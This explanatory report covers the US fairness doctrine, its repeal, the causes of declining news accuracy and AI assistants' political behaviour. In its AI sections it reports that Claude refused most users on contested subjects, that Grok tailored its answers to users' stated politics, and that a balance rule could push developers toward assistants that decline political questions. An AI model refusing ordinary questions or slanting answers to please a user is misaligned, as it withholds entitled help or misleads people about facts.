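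The FCC sent people who complained about news coverage a form saying that it was not "the national arbiter of the 'truth'", according to Rowan (1984), in *Broadcast Fairness*. In 1979 a viewer, Martin Dann, alleged 35 errors in an ABC documentary about the Palestine Liberation Organization. The FCC replied that it could act only on outside evidence of deliberate distortion, which was covered by a policy separate from the fairness doctrine, and it refused to make ABC answer his questions.

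### *Red Lion* and *Tornillo*

In November 1964 WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis spent two minutes attacking Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican who had just lost the presidential election. Cook asked for free time to reply, under the part of the doctrine on personal attacks. The station offered to sell him 15 minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook the time free.

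In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the order 8–0. It reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to a frequency, and that the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of the licence holder. It also said nobody had shown that the scarcity of frequencies was "entirely a thing of the past". Broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversial subjects if they had to give free airtime for replies. The Court thought this speculative, but said it would reconsider if the rules reduced coverage.

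Five years later the Court considered a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply, free of charge, in any newspaper that had attacked them. The *Miami Herald* had criticised Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and would not print his replies. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck the law down. It reasoned that editors who had to print replies "might well conclude that the safe course is to avoid controversy".

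In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to criticism in newspapers, partly because editors might avoid controversy to escape the cost of printing replies. The Court had called the same danger speculative for broadcasters in *Red Lion* (1969), a case the *Tornillo* opinion did not mention. A station manager has as much reason as an editor to avoid the cost of a reply, and arguably more, because the government can decline to renew the station's licence. The two decisions are consistent only if the scarcity of broadcast frequencies justifies treating stations differently from newspapers.

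### How the FCC handled a complaint

The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring programmes for fairness. A viewer who thought a station was one-sided had to name the station, the issue and the date, summarise what it had broadcast, and explain why the issue was controversial and important. The hardest requirement was to give grounds for believing that the station had not aired other views in another programme, since the doctrine applied to everything it broadcast.

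Few people managed this. Rowan found that about half of the letters went into a file marked as needing no response. The staff answered about half of the rest with a five-page form that set out the requirements, and most people who received it never wrote back. Milton Gross, the official in charge, said, "Of course we make it tough," reasoning that stations might avoid controversy if they had to answer every complaint.

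| Fiscal year | Fairness complaints and inquiries | Complaints the FCC put to stations | Rulings against stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–76 | 49,801 | About 200 | About 50 |
| 1980 | 10,301 | 28 | 6 |
| 1981 | 5,932 | Not given | 3 |

The first column overstates the number of real complaints, since 80% to 90% of those counted were telephone calls. Rowan puts the number of letters in an election year at between 1,000 and 2,000, so in 1980 the FCC upheld roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of written complaints. All three rulings in 1981 involved stations that had failed to properly identify who was behind a broadcast, and none was about imbalance alone. The commissioners backed their staff in all 18 fairness appeals between 1979 and 1981.

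A case about motorcycle helmets shows how the FCC measured balance. In September 1979 CBS broadcast a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety, and Abate, a motorcyclists' organisation, complained that it was unfair to opponents of compulsory helmets. The FCC did not ask CBS for a response until September 1980. In April 1981 it ruled that CBS had acted reasonably, noting that the report had given 30 seconds to supporters of compulsory helmets and 15 seconds to opponents.

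Abate's real objection was that CBS had matched an expert against a biker who could not make the case properly. The FCC would not consider the quality of the arguments, because that would have meant editing the programme. Its staff instead timed the speakers with stopwatches, which is objective but can miss the unfairness people are complaining about.

The doctrine worked better when the complaint was simple and there was a deadline. In 1980 KKHI, a San Francisco radio station, ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure on rent control and apparently nothing against it. After an opposing group complained, the FCC gave the station four days to respond, then rejected its first answer as inadequate. Within three weeks of the FCC's first letter, KKHI had given the group 42 free advertisements. This was much faster than IPSO usually is, and voters heard the other side before they voted.

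The usual penalty was a letter of reprimand or an order to air more of the neglected view. The FCC never took away a licence solely for unfairness. It came closest in 1970, when it refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a religious station in Pennsylvania, partly for that reason.

Stations had reason to fear even complaints that failed. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) describes a complaint against KREM-TV, in Spokane, Washington, about its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The station won, but the case lasted 20 months, cost it at least $20,000 in legal fees and took up about 480 hours of staff time. Spokane's three television stations together made profits of about $494,000 in 1972. The Public Media Center, which helped groups to use the doctrine, told the FCC that fighting a challenge to a licence cost a station far more than giving in.

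Most of the bargaining took place before any ruling, so counting rulings understates the doctrine's effect. This bargaining favoured organised groups with lawyers over individual viewers.

### How politicians used the doctrine

In 1963 the Kennedy administration was trying to get a nuclear test-ban treaty through the Senate. A committee that the Democrats had set up and paid for demanded free time to reply whenever a conservative broadcaster attacked the treaty. The party used the same method in the 1964 election. It monitored right-wing radio and gave its supporters a kit on how to demand time, and the campaign won 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

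Hazlett and Sosa add that *Red Lion* grew out of the same campaign. Much of their account comes from a 1975 book by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News. The Democratic National Committee had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance so that a publisher would take it. The committee also told Cook about Hargis's broadcast and helped him complain. Most stations that had carried Hargis's programme dropped it. The Supreme Court seems not to have known any of this when it called the danger to speech speculative.

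Republicans used similar pressure under President Nixon. His aide Charles Colson visited all three television networks in September 1970, and called the heads of CBS about once a month for the next two and a half years. The Republican National Committee also complained under the doctrine after CBS gave the Democrats time to answer Nixon's speeches on Vietnam. The FCC ruled for the Republicans, but a court overturned the decision. For about five months in 1973, CBS did not broadcast analysis immediately after presidential speeches. Its chairman, William Paley, denied giving in to pressure.

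Nixon had other ways to put pressure on broadcasters besides the doctrine. His allies challenged the licences of the *Washington Post*'s television stations in Florida, and he told his chief of staff that the paper would have trouble renewing a licence because of its reporting on Watergate. Supporters of the doctrine argued in 1985 that a hostile government could always use licence renewals or tax audits. The FCC replied that these other methods were no reason to keep the doctrine. That is fair, but it also means that repeal could remove only part of the danger. AI regulation would face the same problem if a government that disliked an assistant's answers could also threaten the developer's permission to operate.

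### The FCC's case for repeal

By 1985 the FCC opposed its own rule. Its chairman, Mark Fowler, had already argued that the market should replace much of broadcast regulation. In its report, the FCC mainly argued that the duty to air opposing views discouraged stations from fulfilling their other duty, to cover controversial issues. The FCC had upheld only one complaint that a station had failed to cover an issue, so a station could meet that duty with very little coverage. Every controversial programme beyond that minimum could oblige the station to air opposing views, which gave it a reason to avoid such programmes.

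Suppose, as an invented example, that a programme on abortion would earn a station $500 and a fairness dispute would cost it $20,000. The station would have a financial incentive to cancel the programme if the chance of a dispute were more than 2.5%, even if it were sure to win the dispute.

The FCC relied heavily on broadcasters for evidence that stations behaved this way. For example, a radio station in southern California had cancelled a series on religious cults, and another company's station had turned down a paid programme about the nuclear arms race. The National Association of Broadcasters supplied 45 such examples. It also cited a 1982 survey in which only 45% of stations had broadcast an editorial in the previous two years.

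Critics objected that 45 examples were few for a whole industry and that some were anonymous. The witnesses also wanted the rule repealed, and a station might avoid editorials for other reasons, such as not wanting to annoy advertisers. The FCC answered that stations were unlikely to admit avoiding important issues, since the doctrine required them to cover such issues. That may explain why there were few examples, but the evidence was still limited.

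Better evidence came from a supporter of the doctrine, the Glass Packaging Institute, a trade association that described its trouble buying advertisements about ballot measures. In California, supporters of a bottle-recycling measure wired 500 stations to demand two free minutes for every minute the industry bought, and about two-thirds of the stations then refused the industry's advertisements. As a result, voters heard less from the industry and no more from the measure's supporters.

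The FCC also argued that the doctrine favoured conventional opinion, because a station had to provide time only for "major" or "significant" views. Finally, it argued that listeners no longer needed the protection. Between 1969 and 1985 the number of radio stations rose from 6,595 to 9,766, and the number of television stations from 837 to 1,208.

The FCC could have enforced the duty to cover issues more strictly, so that stations also took a risk by ignoring them. It rejected this option because officials would then have decided which subjects stations had to discuss. It was probably right about that, but its choice left nobody responsible for covering issues that stations found it profitable to ignore.

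The FCC kept the doctrine in 1985 because Congress might have written it into law when it amended the Communications Act in 1959. A federal appeals court decided in 1986 that Congress had not. In another case, the Meredith Corporation challenged a ruling against its station in Syracuse, New York, which had run advertisements in favour of a nuclear power plant. In early 1987 the appeals court told the FCC to consider Meredith's argument that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

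Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. On 4 August the FCC voted four to none in the Syracuse case to abolish the doctrine. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 without ruling on the constitutional question, so *Red Lion*, which had upheld the doctrine, remained a valid precedent.

### Why cable weakened the argument

Cable television travels by wire, so a new channel takes no frequency from anyone else. Rowan notes that the doctrine applied to programmes that a local cable system originated, but in practice it did not reach national channels such as CNN, which held no broadcast licence and supplied their programmes to local systems. Viewers could change from a station that had to air opposing views to a channel that did not.

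This made the rule look arbitrary and undermined the claim that viewers had few choices. In 1984, 42% of homes with a television could receive more than ten channels without cable, and 74% could when cable was included.

Defenders of the doctrine replied that more people still wanted frequencies than could have them. Economists answered that demand will always exceed supply when the government gives away something valuable. Paper and printing presses are also limited, but this was not generally seen as allowing the government to regulate newspapers. The defenders had a stronger argument about access. Cable cost money, and by 1985 only 43% of homes with a television subscribed. A national channel was also unlikely to cover a dispute about a town's schools.

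Bringing back the doctrine would also have limited reach, because a rule justified by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies would apply to local television stations but not to partisan cable news.

### What happened to radio after repeal

The Supreme Court said in 1969 that experience would show whether the doctrine reduced coverage. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, the economists Hazlett and Sosa (1997) examined what radio stations did after the doctrine was repealed in 1987. They reported that informational formats began to grow relative to others at about the time of repeal, a clear break from the earlier trend.

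They used an industry yearbook that lists every format a station broadcasts for more than 20 hours a week. They sorted the formats from 1975 to 1995 into music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religious, foreign-language and mixed. Their 1998 article gives these shares.

| Share of formats | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| AM, information | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| AM, music | 90.8% | 51.7% |
| FM, information | 4.6% | 7.4% |
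| FM, music | 89.8% | 79.6% |

Informational programming's share of AM radio rose by 2.4 percentage points in the twelve years before the doctrine's repeal in 1987, and by 20.9 points in the next eight. Hazlett and Sosa found the change in AM statistically significant. They did not test FM the same way because FM stations had changed how they reported their formats. They concluded that the doctrine had suppressed informational programming.

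An earlier change supports their view that stations would broadcast information without being forced to. Until 1981, the FCC expected AM stations to devote 8% of their airtime to non-entertainment programming, and FM stations 6%. After it dropped these guidelines, the supply of informational programming hardly changed.

But AM stations were also dropping music. FM sounds better, and it overtook AM in total listening in 1979, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Competition from FM can't easily explain the timing of the shift to information formats, because AM had been losing listeners for years before those formats began to grow quickly, but it may explain much of the shift's size. Music's share of AM formats fell by 39 percentage points between 1975 and 1995, and information formats gained only 23 of those points. The other 16 went to religious, foreign-language and mixed formats,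 so many AM stations were giving up music for reasons that had little to do with news or talk.

The FCC lifted the doctrine for AM and FM on the same day, which makes FM a useful comparison. If the doctrine had been the main restraint on talk and news, FM should have changed a lot too, but information gained less than three points there in twenty years. Hazlett and Sosa reply that talk suits AM because talk listeners don't mind the poorer sound. That explanation is sensible, but it means repeal had a large effect only where music was already in decline.

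Cheap national programmes are harder to rule out as a cause. In 1988 Ed McLaughlin, a former ABC executive, began offering stations Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show without a fee, in return for four minutes of advertising time an hour. A struggling AM station could fill part of its day without paying a presenter. This was only a year after repeal, so yearly figures can't separate the effect of cheap programmes from the effect of repeal. The two causes are also connected, because under the doctrine a station that carried Limbaugh every day would have had to provide time for people who disagreed with him, which would have made the free programme expensive.

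Repeal probably increased the amount of political talk on the radio, but nobody can say by how much, because the FCC lifted the rule for every station at once and left none for comparison. The figures also count formats, not what people learned from them, so three hours of repeating a rumour add as much to the informational share as three hours of careful reporting.

### Does a scarcity argument apply to AI?

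The original argument for the fairness doctrine, that broadcast frequencies were scarce, does not apply to AI assistants. One assistant doesn't interfere with another, and a developer doesn't need a frequency from the government. Hazlett and Sosa made the same point about the internet, where they saw almost no limit on who could speak. In 1997 the Supreme Court relied on a similar contrast between broadcasting and the internet when it struck down a law against indecent material online.

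An American regulator probably couldn't impose a duty of balance on AI assistants on the grounds that only a few companies can afford to build a leading one. The Court heard a similar argument in *Tornillo*, where supporters of the Florida law pointed out that starting a newspaper had become so expensive that most cities had only one. The Court took the problem seriously but still rejected the law. A rule for assistants might survive if the courts decided that an assistant's replies deserve less protection than a newspaper's articles.

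Having many sources also protects people less than the FCC assumed in 1985, because assistants reply in private, where rivals can't contradict them. But this would be just as true with fifty suppliers, so it is a reason to let outsiders test assistants rather than to impose a duty of balance.

Even where the law allowed a duty of balance, it could give AI developers the same incentive it gave radio stations, which was to avoid controversial issues. If developers could be penalized for a one-sided answer about immigration but not for a refusal to answer, their safest course would be to make the assistant decline the question. The FCC tried to prevent such avoidance by also requiring stations to cover controversial issues, but it enforced that requirement once in 38 years.

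## What weakened accuracy in news after 1987

The end of the fairness doctrine in 1987, which many people blame for the state of American news, can't explain much of any decline in accuracy. The doctrine never required stations to get their facts right, and in practice it never applied to national cable channels such as Fox News. After 1987, cable and the internet also brought in new competitors, the government let companies own more stations, newspapers lost most of their advertising, and the political parties moved further apart.

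### Partisanship, falsehood, lost reporting and lost trust

People who say news has got worse may mean that it is more partisan, that it contains more falsehoods, that there is less reporting, or that people trust it less. These changes don't always happen together. A partisan channel can get its facts right, and readers can stop trusting a newspaper that hasn't changed.

Researchers have measured partisanship on cable television fairly well. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, scored the channels' slant from the wording of their transcripts. MSNBC sounded much like CNN in the early 2000s, then moved left after it changed its business strategy around 2006. Fox moved further right, and the gap between the channels widened from 2000 to 2012.

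American newsrooms also shrank. According to the Pew Research Center, newsroom jobs at newspapers fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to about 31,000 in 2020, while online news outlets added only about 10,000. In 2025 the media database company Muck Rack and the campaign group Rebuild Local News estimated that the United States had the equivalent of about eight local journalists per 100,000 people, compared with about 40 in 2002. They counted the two years differently, so the size of that drop is approximate.

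Americans' trust in the mass media has fallen for half a century. Gallup found that 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in 1976, 53% in 1997 and 28% in September 2025. In 2025 the share was 51% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans. Gallup didn't ask the question between 1976 and 1997, so its figures can't show whether the fall sped up after the repeal. Trust is also a poor guide to accuracy, because people may distrust a newspaper for printing an unwelcome truth.

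American news plausibly became less accurate after 1987, but nobody has proved it. This is the change that matters most here, yet hardly anyone has measured it. Nobody seems to have checked comparable samples of news by the same method before and after 1987. Charnley's and Maier's surveys of news sources can't substitute for such a study, because they covered different newspapers and asked different questions.

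### What partisan television did to its viewers

The best studies of partisan news measure its effect on votes. Fox News began in October 1996, and by November 2000 about a fifth of the towns with cable in one large sample could watch it. Whether a town got it early depended a good deal on its cable company. AT&T Broadband offered it in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed a deal later, offered it in 7.5%.

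DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used this accident to compare 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox than in similar towns that didn't. The towns that later got Fox had not been shifting towards the Republicans before the channel existed, which makes it less likely that Fox simply went where conservatives already were. The effect was smaller where viewers had more cable channels.

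DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated that Fox persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who had watched in the past week as a viewer. The estimate was 11% to 28% when they counted only people who had watched for a full half-hour.

Their data had a serious flaw. Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40% of the places counted as having no Fox in 2000 did have it. Such mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the flaw doesn't undermine the basic finding.

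By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu used another source of chance variation, channel numbers. People watch a channel more if it is number 25 than if it is number 65, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever number was free. Where Fox's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it about 2.5 minutes more a week, and the Republican vote share among those drawn in by the number was 0.3 points higher. As a check, they looked at satellite subscribers in the same places, who all had the same national line-up. Fox's local cable number didn't predict how much Fox these subscribers watched. For MSNBC, the estimated effect on votes was close to zero but imprecise.

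The 2.5 minutes a week is an average. Presumably most people watched no more Fox than before and a few watched a lot more, which would make an effect that size more plausible.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how the channels change their views. In the model, removing Fox would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew as Fox gained viewers and moved right. The later figures rest on many assumptions. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect was larger than he and Martin had expected.

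Votes don't measure whether viewers believe true things, but an experiment by political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla comes closer. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they paid 304 of 763 regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020 and left the other 459 alone. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, and the researchers quizzed them to make sure they were watching.

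Afterwards the switchers were 5 points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better. They were 13 points less likely to think that many more police officers would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won the election. Most of them went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and most of the differences faded within about two months.

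Broockman and Kalla attribute the result to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes this as reporting information selectively according to whether it helps the network's side. CNN filters too, so the switchers were not moving from a biased source to a neutral one. They were committed viewers, nearly all Republicans, yet a month of different coverage changed their factual beliefs. A channel can have this effect without broadcasting anything false, which is a reason to worry about any standard that ignores omissions.

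### Owners who slant the news at a cost

If slant only reflected what audiences wanted, a new owner would change a station's politics only to attract more viewers. In September 2017, the conservative-leaning Sinclair Broadcast Group bought 14 local television stations, ten of which produced their own news. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) used transcripts from 743 stations nationwide to compare the stations Sinclair bought with others in the same cities, before and after the purchase.

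Coverage of national politics rose by about three percentage points of airtime, about a quarter more than usual, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. The slant moved right by about one standard deviation, a large shift among stations whose slant is mostly similar. The stations gained no viewers and may have lost a few. Martin and McCrain think lower costs made up for this, because Sinclair could make one national segment and send it to every station, while a report on a town council is useful in only one place.

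Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have attracted its largest audience with a much more centrist slant than it had. They don't establish why it chose otherwise, but its owner's politics are an obvious possible explanation.

One channel's slant can also spread to other outlets. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) reports that Fox News shifted local newspapers to the right, even in their coverage of local schools and hospitals.

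### How slant can pay

Audiences reward slant under some conditions, which two economic models describe. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that people enjoy reading news that confirms their beliefs.

In an invented town of 1,000 households, half are on the left and half are on the right. Each household would pay $5 a month for a neutral newspaper, $7 for one slanted its way and $2 for one slanted against it. A single neutral newspaper can charge $5 and take $5,000 a month. If a second neutral paper opens, the two will undercut each other until neither makes much, because they sell the same thing. But if one moves left and the other right, each can charge its own 500 households $7 and take $3,500. Neither gains by going after the other's readers, because it would have to cut its price to $2 and would take only $2,000 from the whole town.

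Competition therefore makes slant worse in this town, though a reader who bought both papers would get a fairly complete picture. Internal messages in the Dominion case suggest that the pressure is real, since Fox staff worried about losing viewers to Newsmax, a more conservative channel.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that slanting the news can be profitable even when readers want only the truth. Readers can't usually check a story, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports seem likely.

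Suppose a reader is 80% sure that her mayor is honest. She thinks her newspaper is equally likely to be reliable (always right) or careless (right half the time). The paper then finds proof that the mayor took bribes. If it reports this, she reasons that a reliable paper had a 20% chance of reporting bribery, while a careless one had a 50% chance. Her confidence that the paper is reliable falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%.

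| What the paper reports | Her confidence in it if she never learns the truth | Her confidence in it if the proof comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor is honest | 62% | 0% |
| The mayor took bribes | 29% | 67% |

A paper that cares only about its reputation should therefore hide the bribes if she will never find out, and report them if she will. With these numbers, reporting them becomes the better choice once her chance of finding out exceeds about one in three. The example assumes that she doesn't suspect the paper of telling her what she expects to hear. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model, readers do allow for this, and papers still have an incentive to slant.

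Rivals help in this model because a competing paper may print proof that a report was wrong. The effect of competition on accuracy thus depends on whether readers want confirmation or truth, and on how quickly somebody can expose an error. Weather forecasts and football scores stay accurate under either model, but claims about what a tax cut will do in ten years have little protection against error.

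### Weighing the causes

The repeal of the fairness doctrine probably helped political talk radio to grow, but it explains little about cable. Britain kept its rules on broadcast impartiality, yet the share of people there who trust most news fell from 51% in 2015 to 35% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute. The causes may be specific to Britain, such as the dispute over leaving the European Union, but trust in news can evidently fall even where such rules remain.

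The evidence is strongest for new channels as a cause of partisan content and its effects. When most homes had three networks, each network wanted viewers from both parties. Once there were dozens of channels, a channel could survive on viewers from one party. The internet made it much cheaper still to start a news outlet, but no study of the internet's effect has a natural experiment as clean as the arrival of Fox News.

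Looser ownership rules made Sinclair's growth possible. In 1996 Congress abolished the national limit on how many radio stations a company could own and relaxed the limits for television. In 2017 the FCC dropped a rule requiring stations to keep a studio near the community they serve, which made it cheaper to run many stations from a distance. The evidence that this changed the news is good but narrow, since it comes largely from ten newsrooms over a few months.

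The loss of advertising best explains the loss of reporters. American newspapers took in about $49 billion from advertising in 2005 and less than $10 billion in 2020, as advertisers moved to Google, Facebook and free classified sites. Losing this revenue may also have encouraged slant, because in the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, political rewards matter more when each reader brings in less money. A reporter with twice as many stories to write presumably checks each one less carefully, although nobody has shown how much this raised the error rate.

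Political polarisation is both a cause and a result of partisan news. The parties in Congress were moving apart before Fox News existed, so there was already an audience for it. Martin and Yurukoglu found that cable news could account for an increase in public polarisation about as large as the one surveys recorded. But Yurukoglu called that increase "fairly modest" and much smaller than the one in Congress.

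None of this suggests that bringing back a balance rule would have kept news accurate, because advertising paid for the checking and no broadcasting rule could have preserved that revenue.

### Do people choose assistants that agree with them?

The audience for AI assistants could split as the television audience did. In one of two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose between two chatbots for checking headlines, a left-leaning one that drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC and a right-leaning one that drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

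People also sort themselves by party among real products. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans looked at answers from four AI systems and then picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the initial task and 20 in a later one in which the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

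Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had about 10,000 Americans judge AI answers to contentious political questions. Members of each party liked answers that leaned their way more than members of the other party did, but *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Participants also rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models at the time. If Republicans prefer Grok anyway, they may be responding more to the reputation of its owner, Elon Musk, than to its answers.

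*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* suggests that these findings are compatible because people may approve of neutrality when they stop to think about it but enjoy agreement when they are using a product. That would be bad for accuracy, because companies train on what people do in the moment.

Sorting does less harm if every assistant gets the facts right. When He and colleagues assigned people to bots, correct verdicts moved trust in headlines in the right direction whether or not the bot shared the person's politics. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as it rose when the bot called it true. The left-leaning bot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%, although both used the same model and consulted fact-checking sites where they could. Restricting an assistant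 to congenial sources can apparently make it somewhat less accurate.

### Could assistants drift apart?

Training could change an assistant's politics without anyone deciding to change them, whereas at a television channel someone has to make that decision. If conservatives mostly use one assistant and liberals another, and each developer trains on its own users' ratings, the assistants will learn to give different answers, which may attract even more one-sided audiences.

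Törnberg and colleagues took pairs of identical models and trained one on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Gentler training cut this to 3% or 4% in the two models they tried it on. In a smaller test, drawing feedback from the whole population instead of separate audiences reduced the disagreement from 32% to 4%.

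The experiment's audiences were far more lopsided than those of real assistants, its models were small, and its questions were about opinions, so it can't show that leading assistants are diverging or becoming less accurate. It does suggest that an inspector could ask whose ratings a developer trains on. Pooling feedback within one company wouldn't be enough if each company attracts users from a different party.

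A single assistant can also serve both sides by giving them different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused most users on contested subjects, and engaged more with conservatives but didn't adopt their views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that a user's stated ideology affected every model more than any other personal detail tested. In the invented town, an assistant that adapted its answers to each user's politics could sell every household the $7 version without leaving any customers to a rival.

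Openly partisan assistants already exist, though they have not been impressive so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots in 2025. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied when the questions were repeated. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, still scored left of centre even though it cited mostly conservative outlets.

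Owners can slant an assistant faster than Sinclair could change a newsroom. Sinclair had to replace managers and lost journalists who resigned, while Musk needed only a new version of Grok's software. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to "fix" it in the morning, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

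Assistants could also worsen the shortage of reporting, which they depend on. If people read an assistant's summary and don't visit the newspaper that found the facts, the newspaper earns less and can pay fewer reporters. The assistant's summaries may remain accurate but cover fewer subjects.

So far, assistants don't seem to leave people worse informed than web search does. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials in which people who researched British political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. The chatbots were general-purpose, and participants had not chosen them for their politics.

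Under Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a newspaper that knows about a mayor's bribes has reason to print the truth only if its reader is fairly likely to learn it some other way. That chance is probably lower for someone reading an AI assistant's private answers. Published tests would raise it, provided testers asked each assistant the same political questions while posing as a Democrat, as a Republican and as someone who gives no hint of either.

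## How British and American regulators police broadcasters' accuracy

Ofcom in Britain and the FCC in the United States can both punish a station for false news and, in the worst cases, take away its licence. Ofcom rules against broadcasters fairly often, but usually does no more than publish the ruling. The FCC almost never ruled against anyone, but since January 2025 its chairman has repeatedly threatened networks that President Trump dislikes. A body that judged AI assistants' answers could turn out like either regulator.

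### How Ofcom handles a complaint

Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair and the other non-executive members of its board, who choose the chief executive with a minister's approval. An advisory panel interviews candidates for chair, which gives some protection against cronyism. In 2021 the government wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*, but the panel judged him unsuitable. Ministers restarted the contest so that he could apply again. The panel might not have stopped him this time, but he withdrew.

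Ministers have no say in individual Ofcom cases. A viewer has 20 working days to complain, and must take a complaint about the BBC to the BBC first. Under procedures published in 2017, Ofcom's staff aim to decide within 15 working days whether to investigate. If they investigate, they ask the broadcaster for its side, send it a provisional ruling to comment on, and publish a final ruling with reasons. They aim to finish within 50 working days. Ofcom can also open a case without a complaint.

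Most cases end with the published ruling. If a breach was serious, deliberate, reckless or repeated, Ofcom can start a separate process to decide on a penalty. It can make the broadcaster air a summary of the ruling, or fine a commercial station up to £250,000 or 5% of its revenue, whichever is higher. It can also shorten, suspend or revoke most commercial licences.

Ofcom doesn't decide cases by the number of complaints. More than 50,000 people complained in 2021 after Piers Morgan said on ITV that he didn't believe the Duchess of Sussex's account of her mental health. Ofcom found no breach because other people on the programme had challenged him.

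### What Ofcom has punished

Five well-known cases give an idea of how long Ofcom takes and how hard it hits.

| Programme | Fault | Time from broadcast to ruling | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC radio interview with Lord Lawson, 2017 | False claim about global temperatures went unchallenged | 8 months | None |
| Seven RT programmes, 2018 | One-sided coverage, mostly of Syria and the Salisbury poisoning | 8 to 9 months | £200,000 fine |
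| Mark Steyn on GB News, 2022 | Misleading use of Covid vaccine data | 10 months | None |
| GB News question-and-answer session with Rishi Sunak, 2024 | Too little challenge to the prime minister in an election year | 3 months | £100,000 fine |
| BBC documentary about Gaza, 2025 | Didn't disclose that the narrator's father was an official in the Hamas-run government | 8 months | Order to broadcast the ruling |

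Steyn's case most closely resembles a typical AI error. He used official figures to argue that a third vaccine dose made people more likely to catch Covid and die of it. The two groups he compared differed in age and health, so the figures could not support his conclusion. Ofcom found that he had materially misled viewers, even though each number was real.

Both fines in the table were for lack of impartiality. None of the three factual failures cost the broadcaster any money.

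### RT loses its licence

RT, a news channel funded by the Russian state, challenged its fine in the High Court and the Court of Appeal and lost both times. Ofcom opened 29 investigations into the channel's coverage in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 18 March it revoked the licence without finishing the investigations, because it no longer considered the company behind RT "fit and proper" to hold one. Russia had just made it a crime to depart from the official account of the war, so RT could not obey both Russian law and the British impartiality rules.

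Ofcom's decision against RT is uncomfortable because it came before the regulator had finished 29 investigations and while politicians in both main parties were calling for action. But the decision rested on a public law and a record that courts had already examined, not on one report that a minister disliked. It also changed little in practice, since EU sanctions had already taken RT off British screens.

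Revoking a foreign broadcaster's licence can provoke retaliation. Ofcom revoked the licence of the Chinese state channel CGTN in February 2021, and a week later China banned BBC World News.

### The High Court overrules Ofcom

GB News, a right-leaning channel launched in 2021, has employed several politicians as presenters. Ofcom's code barred politicians from acting as newsreaders in news programmes except in unusual circumstances. In March 2024 Ofcom ruled that five GB News programmes had broken the code because Conservative MPs had read out news in them.

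GB News challenged two of the five rulings in court, both about episodes of a show presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg. In one he had announced the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump, and in the other he had reported on a fatal attack in Nottingham. On 28 February 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed both rulings because Ofcom had applied a rule for news programmes to news items within current affairs programmes, which the code treated as a separate category.

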